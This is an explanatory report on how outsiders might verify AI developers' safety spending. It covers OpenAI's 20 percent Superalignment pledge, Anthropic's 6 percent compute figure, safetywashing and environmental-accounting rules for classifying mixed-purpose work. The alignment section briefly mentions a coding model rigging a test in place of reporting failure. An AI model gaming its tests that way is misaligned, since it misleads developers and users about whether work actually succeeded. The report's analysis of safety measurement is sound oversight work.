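# Verifying how much of AI developers' effort goes to safety

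## What safety effort is and why outsiders cannot see it

Safety effort is the money, staff time and computing power that an AI developer devotes to making its systems less likely to cause harm. A safety share is that effort as a fraction of a stated total, such as all the computing power the developer uses for research. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, often talk about both. In 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to one safety programme. But developers have no common definition of safety effort, and they mostly keep the accounts and computer records behind such figures private. If a developer says it spends a tenth of its research budget on safety, outsiders do not know what it counted, and could not check the figure even if they did.

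### What a frontier developer spends money on

Most of the money goes on computing power, or compute, which means time on very large numbers of specialised chips. Training a model takes compute because the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts it until it performs well. Answering customers takes further compute because the finished model runs again for every request, which engineers call inference. In February 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, set out the expenses of three developers for which it could find enough information: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. In the table, "R&D compute" is computing power that a company uses to build and study models rather than to serve customers.

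| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion, including other costs (30%) | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
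| Other | in the row above | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

The two Chinese columns come from documents that MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic column is based on press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year, and Epoch AI calls it "somewhat speculative".

The table has no row for safety, and outsiders could not add one because safety costs are spread across its other rows. Safety researchers draw salaries, run experiments on the R&D chips and operate filters on the chips that serve customers.

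R&D compute covers more than final training runs, the runs that produce the models a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took 9.6 percent of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video-generation models. The rest of the three companies' R&D compute went to things like trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, tests of new ideas and unreleased models. The percentages are rough because Denain and Wu estimated the amount of arithmetic in each run, converted it into chip-hours by assuming how fast the chips actually ran, and multiplied by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

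Still, final runs account for a minority of the spending at all three companies. A final run usually leaves a public trace, a named model, but the other three quarters or more of the spending leaves hardly any. Most safety experiments presumably belong to that hidden part and run on the same chips as capability research, which is work that makes models able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply.

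Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. One percent of that is about $100 million, so a small change in the share spent on safety can mean a lot of money.

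The share of spending that goes to safety also depends on which total is used. R&D World reports that Anthropic's research and development expense for the first half of 2026 was $9.74 billion, while the company's revenue and operating loss for the same months imply operating costs of about $17 billion. A hypothetical safety budget of $500 million would be 5.1 percent of the research and development expense but 2.9 percent of the operating costs.

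### What people mean by safety work

Safety effort covers several different jobs. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, for example by training a coding model to report that its program failed instead of rigging the test. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings and might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model states something false. Dangerous-capability testers measure what a model could do if someone misused it, and might ask it to break into a mock company network. Once the model is on sale, a safeguard classifier, a second model that checks inputs or outputs for misuse, can block a request for help with making a nerve agent. Security staff guard against theft, for instance by limiting who can copy the file of numbers that makes up the trained model.

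Even this short list includes work that is hard to classify, since any software company guards its files. Mixed-purpose work, which improves both safety and capability, is even harder to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, but also makes it a better product. Statistical agencies have formal rules for cases like this in other fields, but AI developers have no common rule.

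People also disagree about which harms to count. A researcher who worries mainly about human extinction may not count work to stop a chatbot from insulting people as safety effort, while someone who works on the harms of present-day systems would reasonably include it.

Safety effort is a measure of inputs, namely the money, staff time and compute that a developer puts into safety work, however that work is defined. The outputs are papers, test results and working safeguards, and the outcome, if things go well, is less harm. The size of the input does not determine the outcome. A developer might spend heavily on a classifier that misses most misuse, or find a cheap training method that prevents much of it. Everybody cares about outcomes, but they are hard to measure, because the worst harms that safety researchers hope to prevent are rare or have never happened, and nobody can count the disasters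 that a company averted. A company can at least promise a budget in advance, and an auditor could, in principle, add up what it spent.

### What reaches the public

Disclosure means a company publishes a figure. Assurance means an independent practitioner examines the company's report and states a conclusion about its accuracy. A company can have one without the other. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that auditors examined OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which showed costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, but that the public learned of this only through the journalist Ed Zitron, whose reporting the *Financial Times* verified.

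Companies' statements about safety tend not to be independently checked. On the cover of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, Anthropic describes its status as a public benefit corporation as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. The cover also carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". An outside accounting firm audits the annual accounts in such a prospectus, but its opinion does not cover what management writes about the company's commitments.

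The public usually gets neither disclosure nor assurance about how companies divide their compute. Denain and Wu write that companies "rarely disclose how they allocate their compute", and Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 shows how far an outsider can get. Epoch AI started from documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists had seen, when the last quarter of the year was still a forecast. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which made the research bill $2 billion. It then combined research and training into a single $5 billion figure, because how OpenAI distinguishes them is not public. An outsider who cannot separate research from training is unlikely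 to be able to separate safety research from the rest.

The uncertainty about a single model can be larger still. For the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost about $130 million if all the low figures were right and about $1.2 billion if all the high ones were, though neither extreme is likely.

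Published documents help a great deal, but they still leave room for confusion. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's spending on R&D compute at $142 million for the nine months to September 2025. Denain and Wu, also working from the listing documents, put it at $141 million for the twelve months to the same date. Together, these figures would leave no spending for the last quarter of 2024, so one of the two periods is probably mislabelled.

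Researchers can also look for evidence of safety effort in what companies reveal incidentally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing capacity of five frontier developers, and a separate Epoch AI analysis put OpenAI's use at 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. But chip counts do not distinguish safety experiments from capability experiments, and an advertisement for a safety researcher does not show what that person will end up doing or how much compute the company will let them use.

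### Relabelling and safetywashing

A developer can therefore easily raise its reported figure through reclassification, or relabelling, which means moving existing activity into the safety category without changing the work. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of R&D compute, 50 of them for safety, and the next year also counts 100 units of its existing instruction-following training as safety work. Its safety share rises from 5 to 15 percent, although it uses its compute exactly as before. The company need not have lied, because following instructions does make a model safer in some ways.

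Safetywashing means presenting capability gains or ordinary product work as progress on safety. It is the AI version of greenwashing, which means making a firm's environmental record look better than it is. Jay Westerveld coined the term greenwashing with hotels in mind that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and saved on laundry. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the AI term on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. A reader replied that people in AI ethics had been using the word in 2018, but Scholl's short post gave it a definition and some examples.

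One of Scholl's examples was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that the oil company Chevron spent little to maintain and many millions to advertise, though Scholl warned that the figures came from a book unlikely to be fair to Chevron. The AI example was a start-up that wanted to train models to operate every API in the world (an API is an interface through which one program uses another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but allowed that it might have merits an outsider had missed.

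Scholl also thought that the hotel signs probably help the environment a little, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. Relabelled safety work is often similar in that the activity is real and may well be useful, so a critic looking for a fake project will not find one. But the relabelling makes it misleading to compare a company's figure with last year's or with another company's.

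### Who acts on the figure

AI developers benefit from a high figure for safety effort because people base decisions on it. Researchers who worry about AI choose employers partly by how seriously each one takes safety, and good researchers are scarce. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system wants a supplier unlikely to embarrass it. Legislators may see less need for a mandatory rule when companies already appear to spend a lot on safety. A developer that would put more into safety if its competitors did the same needs to know whether they are.

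Investors are harder to please, because some fear lawsuits and accidents and want evidence of care, while others think safety spending earns nothing. Mowshowitz (2026) read the October version of Anthropic's prospectus closely and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". This is one blogger's judgement of tone, but if it is right, a developer may have reason to give recruits a large figure for safety effort and shareholders a small one. A loose definition of safety effort would let it do both.

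### Why compare with environmental reporting

Companies have published figures on their environmental impact for decades, at first by choice and later, in many countries, because the law required it. The public cares about this impact but cannot see most of it, and companies benefit from reporting good figures. Accounting firms have learned to check these reports, and researchers have studied whether firms that reported more also polluted less. AI safety has no comparable record yet, so environmental reporting is the best available guide to how companies behave when they report on themselves.

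The comparison with emissions is a much poorer guide to measurement. A factory can calculate its tonnes of carbon dioxide from the fuel it burns, regardless of why it burned the fuel. Compute has units as well, such as chip-hours, but safety has none. Whether a chip-hour went to safety depends on what the work was for, and sometimes on what somebody later decides it was for. A tonne of carbon dioxide is also much closer to the harm itself, whereas a million dollars of safety research may prevent a great deal of harm or none. Safety effort is more like the money firms spend on environmental protection, where somebody also has to decide whether a company bought its new boiler for cleaner air or cheaper heating.

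## What developers have claimed and what is known

Two frontier developers have publicly given a figure for the share of their compute that goes to safety. OpenAI promised 20 percent in July 2023, and Anthropic reported about 6 percent in September 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had obtained by a certain date, while Anthropic measured a share of the research compute it used in a single week. Former insiders say OpenAI did not keep its promise, and outsiders cannot yet repeat Anthropic's measurement.

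### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, who had run its existing alignment team. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. The plan needed a lot of compute because, as the South China Morning Post reported, the team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human and then run it on an enormous scale.

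OpenAI announced that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and that it would use this compute "over the next four years".

The 20% is therefore a share of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and doesn't include chips it obtained later. Many people missed this. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases. Leike also left out the qualification when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

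OpenAI also did not explain how it would spread the compute over the four years. According to a person familiar with the team's work, nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, *Fortune*). It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

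These readings imply very different amounts of compute. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured chips that provide 100 units of compute a year, and that its capacity then doubled every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth year. These numbers are invented, but AI developers' capacity has in fact grown quickly. The table shows the team's share of OpenAI's total compute in each year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
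|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The bottom row shows what much of the public thought OpenAI had promised. Even the most generous reading that fits OpenAI's words comes to about a quarter of that amount over four years, and the other two readings come to about a fifteenth.

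The word "secured" is vague as well. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or it could also include capacity that a cloud provider had agreed to deliver later. To turn the 20 percent into an amount of computing power, an outsider would need to know which meaning was intended and how many chips it covered.

OpenAI also did not say whether the 20 percent of compute it pledged would come on top of the safety work it was already doing. According to AIwire, Leike tweeted that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, so some of the pledged compute may have gone to projects that would have continued anyway. One of the three parts of OpenAI's earlier alignment research was training AI systems with human feedback. Such training is a standard example of mixed-purpose work because it also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. If OpenAI counted it towards the pledge,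 the company could reach 20 percent much more easily than by funding new research on superintelligence.

### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team of about 25 people. A few days later, Kahn reported that the team had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

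The sources said OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the Superalignment team far less than the pledge had led it to expect. Between quarterly meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, or extra chips for new projects, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

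In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. But one of the sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

All the sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Departing employees had signed agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never enforced this clause and was changing the paperwork. Anonymous former colleagues can have grudges, but Leike said much the same under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

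The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its budget. On this account, the team may have lost its compute mainly through office politics. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, in which case OpenAI may never have planned to supply the compute. Either way, the public pledge did little to protect the team when it competed for chips inside the company.

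Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They also described a shift towards testing the models OpenAI was developing and away from more theoretical work on future ones. This may be a sensible research strategy, but it also makes safety work harder to distinguish from the ordinary work of preparing a product for release.

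### The dispute over whom the pledge was for

In the summer of 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". OpenAI replied that it continued to uphold its commitment of "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", and that the pledge had always applied to "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team". Altman made the same point publicly.

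If OpenAI is right about this, it could have given the Superalignment team very little compute and still kept its promise. Kahn's sources knew how much their own team received, but they may not have known how much the company's other safety projects used.

OpenAI's July 2023 announcement gives its reading some support. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet", which implies there could be others, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But it introduced the team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, and people inside and outside the company generally took the compute to be for that team.

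OpenAI also made the pledge's purpose much broader. In 2023 it promised compute for superintelligence alignment, but in 2024 it wrote of "AI safety", which includes work to stop today's ChatGPT from giving dangerous medical advice. Such work would hardly have counted as superintelligence alignment. OpenAI also replaced "over the next four years" with "over a multi-year period", which sets no deadline.

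The senators had asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, without specifying a date. OpenAI's answer was accurate because it included the words "we had secured", but a senator who did not know the wording of the original pledge would probably not have noticed the difference.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still say that it has time. Catching up would also take a smaller share of its compute now than it would have earlier. With the invented numbers in the table, the most generous reading that fits OpenAI's words requires 80 units over four years, and OpenAI could supply all 80 in the last year with a tenth of that year's compute. Nobody can yet prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as literally worded. Proving in 2027 that OpenAI kept it would require a list of what the company counts toward the pledge.

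In April 2026 the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the pledge in a *New Yorker* article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" They discussed the article with Klonick on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). The best-known figure from their reporting is the share the team received, between 1 and 2 percent. An unsigned online summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, gives the same range and adds that the compute was often on the company's oldest hardware.

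It is unclear from the summary what the 1 to 2 percent is a share of. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled since July 2023, 1 to 2 percent of its current compute would be 2 to 4 percent of the 2023 stock. That is still far below 20 percent, and it fits Kahn's report that the team got nothing close to the promised amount. It supports the claim that OpenAI broke its word less well, because one of Kahn's sources thought the pledge might allow 1 or 2 percent in the early years.

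The age of the hardware matters when measuring safety effort, because newer chips do much more arithmetic per hour. A team with 2 percent of the chips may have well under 2 percent of the computing power if its chips are the oldest ones. OpenAI promised part of the stock that it owned or rented in 2023. By 2027, a company could fully keep such a promise using only chips that its other researchers no longer wanted.

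### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published its figure on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI systems do by themselves, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A slowdown would need a measure that competitors can check, and they can count chips more easily than ideas.

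Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. This figure is much more useful than OpenAI's pledge because it has a stated period and total, and it describes something that has already happened. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion, and 6 percent of that is about $250 million. The same share would now be worth considerably more.

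Anthropic counted mixed-purpose work as capability research, so a project that made Claude both safer and more useful added nothing to the 6 percent. Anthropic also left out safeguard classifiers, with good reason, because they mostly run on the chips that serve customers, which are not part of R&D compute. But a company may devote substantial resources to these classifiers, and a measure of Anthropic's whole safety effort would have to include them.

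Both decisions make the figure lower than it could have been. If another 10 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute went to mixed-purpose work, a company with a looser definition could have reported 16 percent for the same week. Anthropic did not choose its definition to produce an impressive number, which is some reason to trust the figure. However, a low starting point could also make it easier to report growth later, especially if the definition loosens.

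Outsiders still have to take this figure on trust, because Anthropic decided which of its own work counted as safety and they have not been able to check those decisions. The company plans to let independent evaluators inside to monitor figures like this one.

Anthropic's numbers also cover only one week, so they cannot show whether the safety share is rising or falling, or whether that week was typical. Anthropic calls them a snapshot and expects them to shift if developers agree to slow down. Suppose safety researchers use 60 units of compute every week and the company's R&D normally uses 1,000. Their share is 6 percent. If the company starts a large training run and its weekly R&D compute rises to 1,500, the share drops to 4 percent, although the safety researchers' work has not changed. A few large safety experiments could instead raise the share. A company could avoid this problem by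 reporting a yearly average or by reporting every week.

Compute also doesn't measure staff time. A company may pay a researcher to spend a month thinking about how a safety test could fail, and that work uses hardly any chips. If safety work needs more staff time per chip than capability research does, safety's share of compute understates the effort that goes into it.

### Anthropic's 12 percent

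Anthropic gave a second safety share for the same week, covering only the compute used for AI-driven research and development, meaning research that AI systems carry out largely by themselves. About 12 percent of that compute went to safety.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported instead that AI-driven research made up about 12 percent of all Anthropic's R&D compute. The two statements use different denominators and describe different quantities. In EconoTimes' version, the figure measures how much research Anthropic has handed over to AI systems, not how much of its effort goes to safety.

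Read correctly, the two figures together reveal something that neither does alone. Let *a* be the fraction of R&D compute used for AI-driven research, and let *s* be the safety share of the remaining R&D compute. The overall safety share is then a weighted average:

6% = *a* × 12% + (1 − *a*) × *s*

Since *s* cannot be negative, *a* cannot be more than about one half. If AI-driven research had used more than half of the compute, the 12 percent of that compute used for safety would by itself have put the overall share above 6 percent. If *a* were 20 percent, *s* would be 4.5 percent. The calculation assumes that Anthropic used the same definition of safety for both figures and that AI-driven research is part of its R&D total.

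The formula also implies that the safety share was higher in AI-driven research than in the rest. Anthropic may deliberately give its AI research agents safety problems, or safety experiments may just be easier to automate. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic counts large training runs outside AI-driven research, which would add a lot of capability compute to the rest. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents as ways to control the pace of development. A developer under such rules would have a strong interest in how each job was classified.

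### Why 20 percent and 6 percent do not conflict

Anthropic measured a week just after the start of the fourth year of OpenAI's pledge. In the invented example above, OpenAI could by then be giving the work only 2.5 percent of its compute and still be keeping the most generous version of the pledge that its wording allows. Comparing the two companies' numbers directly may therefore mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI promised more than three times as much as Anthropic delivers.

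That 2.5 percent would be a share of all compute, including the chips that serve customers, whereas Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of R&D compute alone. If half of a company's compute went to R&D, 2.5 percent of the total would equal 5 percent of its R&D compute. So a pledge that sounded like 20 percent and a measurement of 6 percent could amount to much the same level of effort. OpenAI's real numbers may be quite different, but finding out requires knowing how much compute it had in 2023 and how much it has now.

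### Estimates from publications

Outsiders who cannot inspect a company's chips can still read its papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney et al., 2024) sorts the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 by the kind of problem each one addressed. This helps identify neglected topics, but calculating safety's share of a company's papers would also require counting its papers on other subjects.

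A later study, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, classified the titles of companies' blog posts and papers as safety research or other work. Its author was most surprised by a "very robust downwards trend for Anthropic", and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023. Someone who looked only at recent publications, the author added, might rank it equal to a competitor.

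Classifying publications by title takes little work, and anyone can repeat it, whereas outsiders can't reproduce either company's own figure. But titles give little information about a paper's purpose. A paper called "Training models to admit uncertainty" could be about honesty, winning customers, or both. Counting titles also gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that used thousands of chips for months.

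The most serious objection to measuring safety effort by publications is that companies publish selectively. A developer gains little from telling competitors how it made a model more capable, so most frontier capability work is never published. Safety research is less secret, partly because researchers want other companies to use it and partly because publishing it helps the company's reputation. Suppose a company completes 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects in a year, and publishes 50 of each. Safety would then make up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects.

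Selective publishing can also distort trends. If the same company published 100 capability projects the next year, the safety share of its publications would fall from 50 to 33 percent with no change in its research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raises this possibility for Anthropic, whose product teams, such as the one behind the programming tool Claude Code, may have begun to write more for the public. A decline in the safety share of Anthropic's publications is therefore weak evidence that it does relatively less safety research than it used to, and better evidence about what it chooses to publish.

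Comparing publications with Anthropic's 6 percent figure would not be very informative. Selective publishing alone would likely raise safety's share of publications well above 6 percent, even if Anthropic's measurement is exactly right.

### Other developers

There is no known public figure for the share of compute that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer uses for safety. These companies may still do a substantial amount of safety work, and Google DeepMind publishes a good deal of it. Epoch AI's breakdown of MiniMax's and Z.ai's expenses does not list safety separately. For all of these companies, outsiders cannot tell whether the share is closer to 1 percent or to the third of R&D that some researchers have proposed as a target.

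## Where to draw the line around safety spending

Measuring how much of its research budget a developer spends on safety requires deciding which work counts. Environmental statisticians faced the same problem in measuring what factories spend on environmental protection, and they use two main rules. Under the primary-purpose rule, an activity counts in full if protecting the environment is its main aim, and not at all otherwise. Under the additional-cost rule, a company counts only the extra money it spends because of environmental protection. Depending on the rule, an AI developer could report spending 5 percent or 25 percent of the same budget on safety.

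### The primary-purpose rule

The international standard for environmental accounts, the United Nations' *SEEA Central Framework*, sorts payments by "the purpose underlying each transaction". Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, explains how to apply the standard in its handbook for national statisticians, *Environmental protection expenditure accounts* (2017). European countries have to add up what they spend on activities whose main purpose is to prevent, reduce or eliminate pollution and other environmental damage.

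Sewage treatment obviously counts as environmental protection spending. Energy saving counts only when its main aim is to protect the environment, so what a factory spends on insulating its pipes to cut its fuel bill doesn't count, even though the factory pollutes less as a result. Recycling counts only to the extent that it replaces waste management.

This rule is hard to apply because a statistician can't observe purposes directly. Eurostat lists several kinds of evidence that could be used instead, including an activity's purpose in law, the purpose the company states, its presumed effect and its proven effect. It settled on the activity's "technical nature", meaning its inputs, process and outputs. An activity counts if it is technically suited to reducing pollution, "whatever the stated motivations". A statistician can recognise a wastewater plant without knowing why its owner built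 it. This approach is attractive for AI because a company's description of its own motives is the evidence outsiders have most reason to doubt.

National statisticians usually look up a payment's purpose in a standard classification rather than debating it case by case. The classification comes with rulings on borderline cases. Public transport does not count as environmental protection, even if the buses are clean, because nobody could separate its environmental purpose from aims like safer traffic. Making a product does not count just because its packaging is biodegradable. Equipment that protects workers from fumes is also excluded, as is hospital treatment for people made ill by pollution. Some of these rulings look harsh, but countries that follow them at least exclude the same things.

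### The additional-cost rule

All-or-nothing counting works badly for a product like low-sulphur fuel. Drivers buy it to run their cars, so its main purpose is not environmental, but refiners design it to pollute less. Eurostat therefore counts only the extra cost compared with an equivalent normal product. If ordinary fuel cost €1.50 a litre and low-sulphur fuel cost €1.55, Eurostat would count five cents a litre.

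The United Nations is now revising its standard, and Arturo de la Fuente, who helped write the Eurostat handbook, has drafted a note on this problem with Rodrigo Pizarro. The note, *Primary and secondary purpose* (2025), points out that some extra costs are easy to separate and others are impossible to. An engineer who raises a planned bridge to allow for climate change can price the extra height, and a buyer can compare the price of an electric car with that of a similar petrol car. But when a company plants a forest for timber, the same trees also remove carbon dioxide from the air, so no part of its spending can be singled out as the cost of removing carbon.

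Even a separable cost has to be measured against something the company did not buy. This often gets harder over time because the cleaner product becomes the normal one. Lead-free petrol is one of Eurostat's examples of an environmental good, but European filling stations stopped selling leaded petrol decades ago, so there is no current price to subtract. Under the rule, a company that saves money by switching to a cleaner solvent also has a negative additional cost, even though it may have done more for the local river than a neighbour with an expensive treatment plant.

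### Filters and cleaner processes

A factory can cut pollution by putting a filter at the end of the pipe or chimney, which leaves the production line unchanged, or by changing the process so that it produces less pollution.

The cost of a pollution filter is easy to work out. If a factory pays €2 million for one and €100,000 a year to run it, the whole amount is environmental spending, because the filter makes nothing the factory can sell. An auditor can check the amount against the invoices.

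Now suppose the factory instead replaces an old furnace with a €12 million one that emits less, burns less fuel and makes better steel. The invoice doesn't show how much of the price is for lower emissions. If the manufacturer also sells a dirtier but otherwise identical furnace for €11 million, the additional cost is €1 million. If it doesn't, somebody at the factory has to guess what such a furnace would cost. Under the primary-purpose rule, the factory would count either the full €12 million or nothing, depending on what the furnace is mainly for.

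Statistical offices have tried to deal with this by asking about the two kinds of investment separately. The European figures in AllThatStats' *Environmental protection expenditure by environmental domains (NACE Rev. 2, B-E)* have one line for pollution control equipment and another for equipment "linked to cleaner technology", so a reader who distrusts the cleaner technology estimates can still use the other line. But the separate questions were not easy to answer, and a paper from Statistics Sweden describes Eurostat's plans for general definitions of both kinds of investment, with concrete lists of examples to help companies fill in the forms.

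The United States had a similar survey, called Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures. The Census Bureau ran it in most years from 1973 to 1994, and again for 1999 and 2005. In the earlier surveys, the bureau asked manufacturers separately about end-of-line equipment and about changes to their production processes. For a process change, the plant's staff had to estimate how much of the cost was for pollution control.

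### Carrying the distinction over to AI

A safeguard classifier resembles a factory's filter. It is a separate model with its own training runs and chips, and the company could switch it off and still have a product to sell. Its running cost grows with the number of customer requests, as a filter's does with the factory's output. To find out what its classifiers cost, a company mostly needs good bookkeeping.

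Training a model to behave well resembles the cleaner process. In preference training, people or other AI systems compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The same training run may teach the model to write clearly, follow instructions and refuse to help poison somebody. To find the additional cost of safety, an accountant would need the price of an equivalent normal product, in this case the same model trained by a company that did not care about harm. No such model is on the market, and even that company would do a good deal of preference training, since few businesses would pay for a chatbot that insults their customers.

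The accountant could instead count the comparisons that concern harm. If they made up an eighth of the total, the accountant would record an eighth of the cost as safety spending. This is a reasonable way to divide the cost, but it doesn't measure what the additional-cost rule counts, because the company might have bought many of those comparisons anyway to protect its reputation.

Both rules would leave out some costs of safety. A developer that delays a profitable model by a month to fix a dangerous flaw may lose a lot of revenue, but lost revenue is not recorded as spending.

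Eurostat's test of technical nature helps with some AI work. A model that detects requests for nerve agents has few other uses, regardless of who built it or why. The test helps less with research, because two teams could use identical code and chips for different purposes. One may give a model hacking tasks to find out whether it is dangerous, while another gives it the same tasks to improve a product for security firms. An auditor would have to find out what happened to the results, particularly whether anyone used them to train the next model.

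Eurostat's rulings on borderline cases are useful too. By analogy with the biodegradable packaging, when a capability experiment runs under a safety monitor, only the monitor counts as safety spending. If a developer pays to repair hospitals' software before AI-assisted hackers can attack it, that work is valuable but doesn't count, because it protects people from a danger without making the developer's own models less dangerous. Eurostat excludes hospital treatment of pollution victims on similar grounds.

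### One budget under several rules

The budget in this table is invented. A developer spends 100 units on research and development in a year, and each column shows how many of those units count as safety spending under a different rule. The classifier row covers only building the classifiers, because the cost of running them for customers would fall outside the research budget.

| Activity | Units spent | Dedicated safety research only | Primary purpose | Additional cost | Any safety benefit |
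|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability experiments | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference training | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Reliability | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Security | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Alignment and interpretability | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Safety share** | | **5%** | **12%** | **11%** | **25%** |

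The additional-cost column counts only one unit of preference training and one unit of security, on the assumption that the developer would have spent the rest even if it did not care about safety. Only the developer could know whether that is true, and even it may not. If it claimed that four units of preference training were additional rather than one, its safety share would rise from 11 to 14 percent, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

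The primary-purpose and additional-cost rules give different figures for both security and preference training, but the differences happen to nearly cancel out, so the totals here are almost the same.

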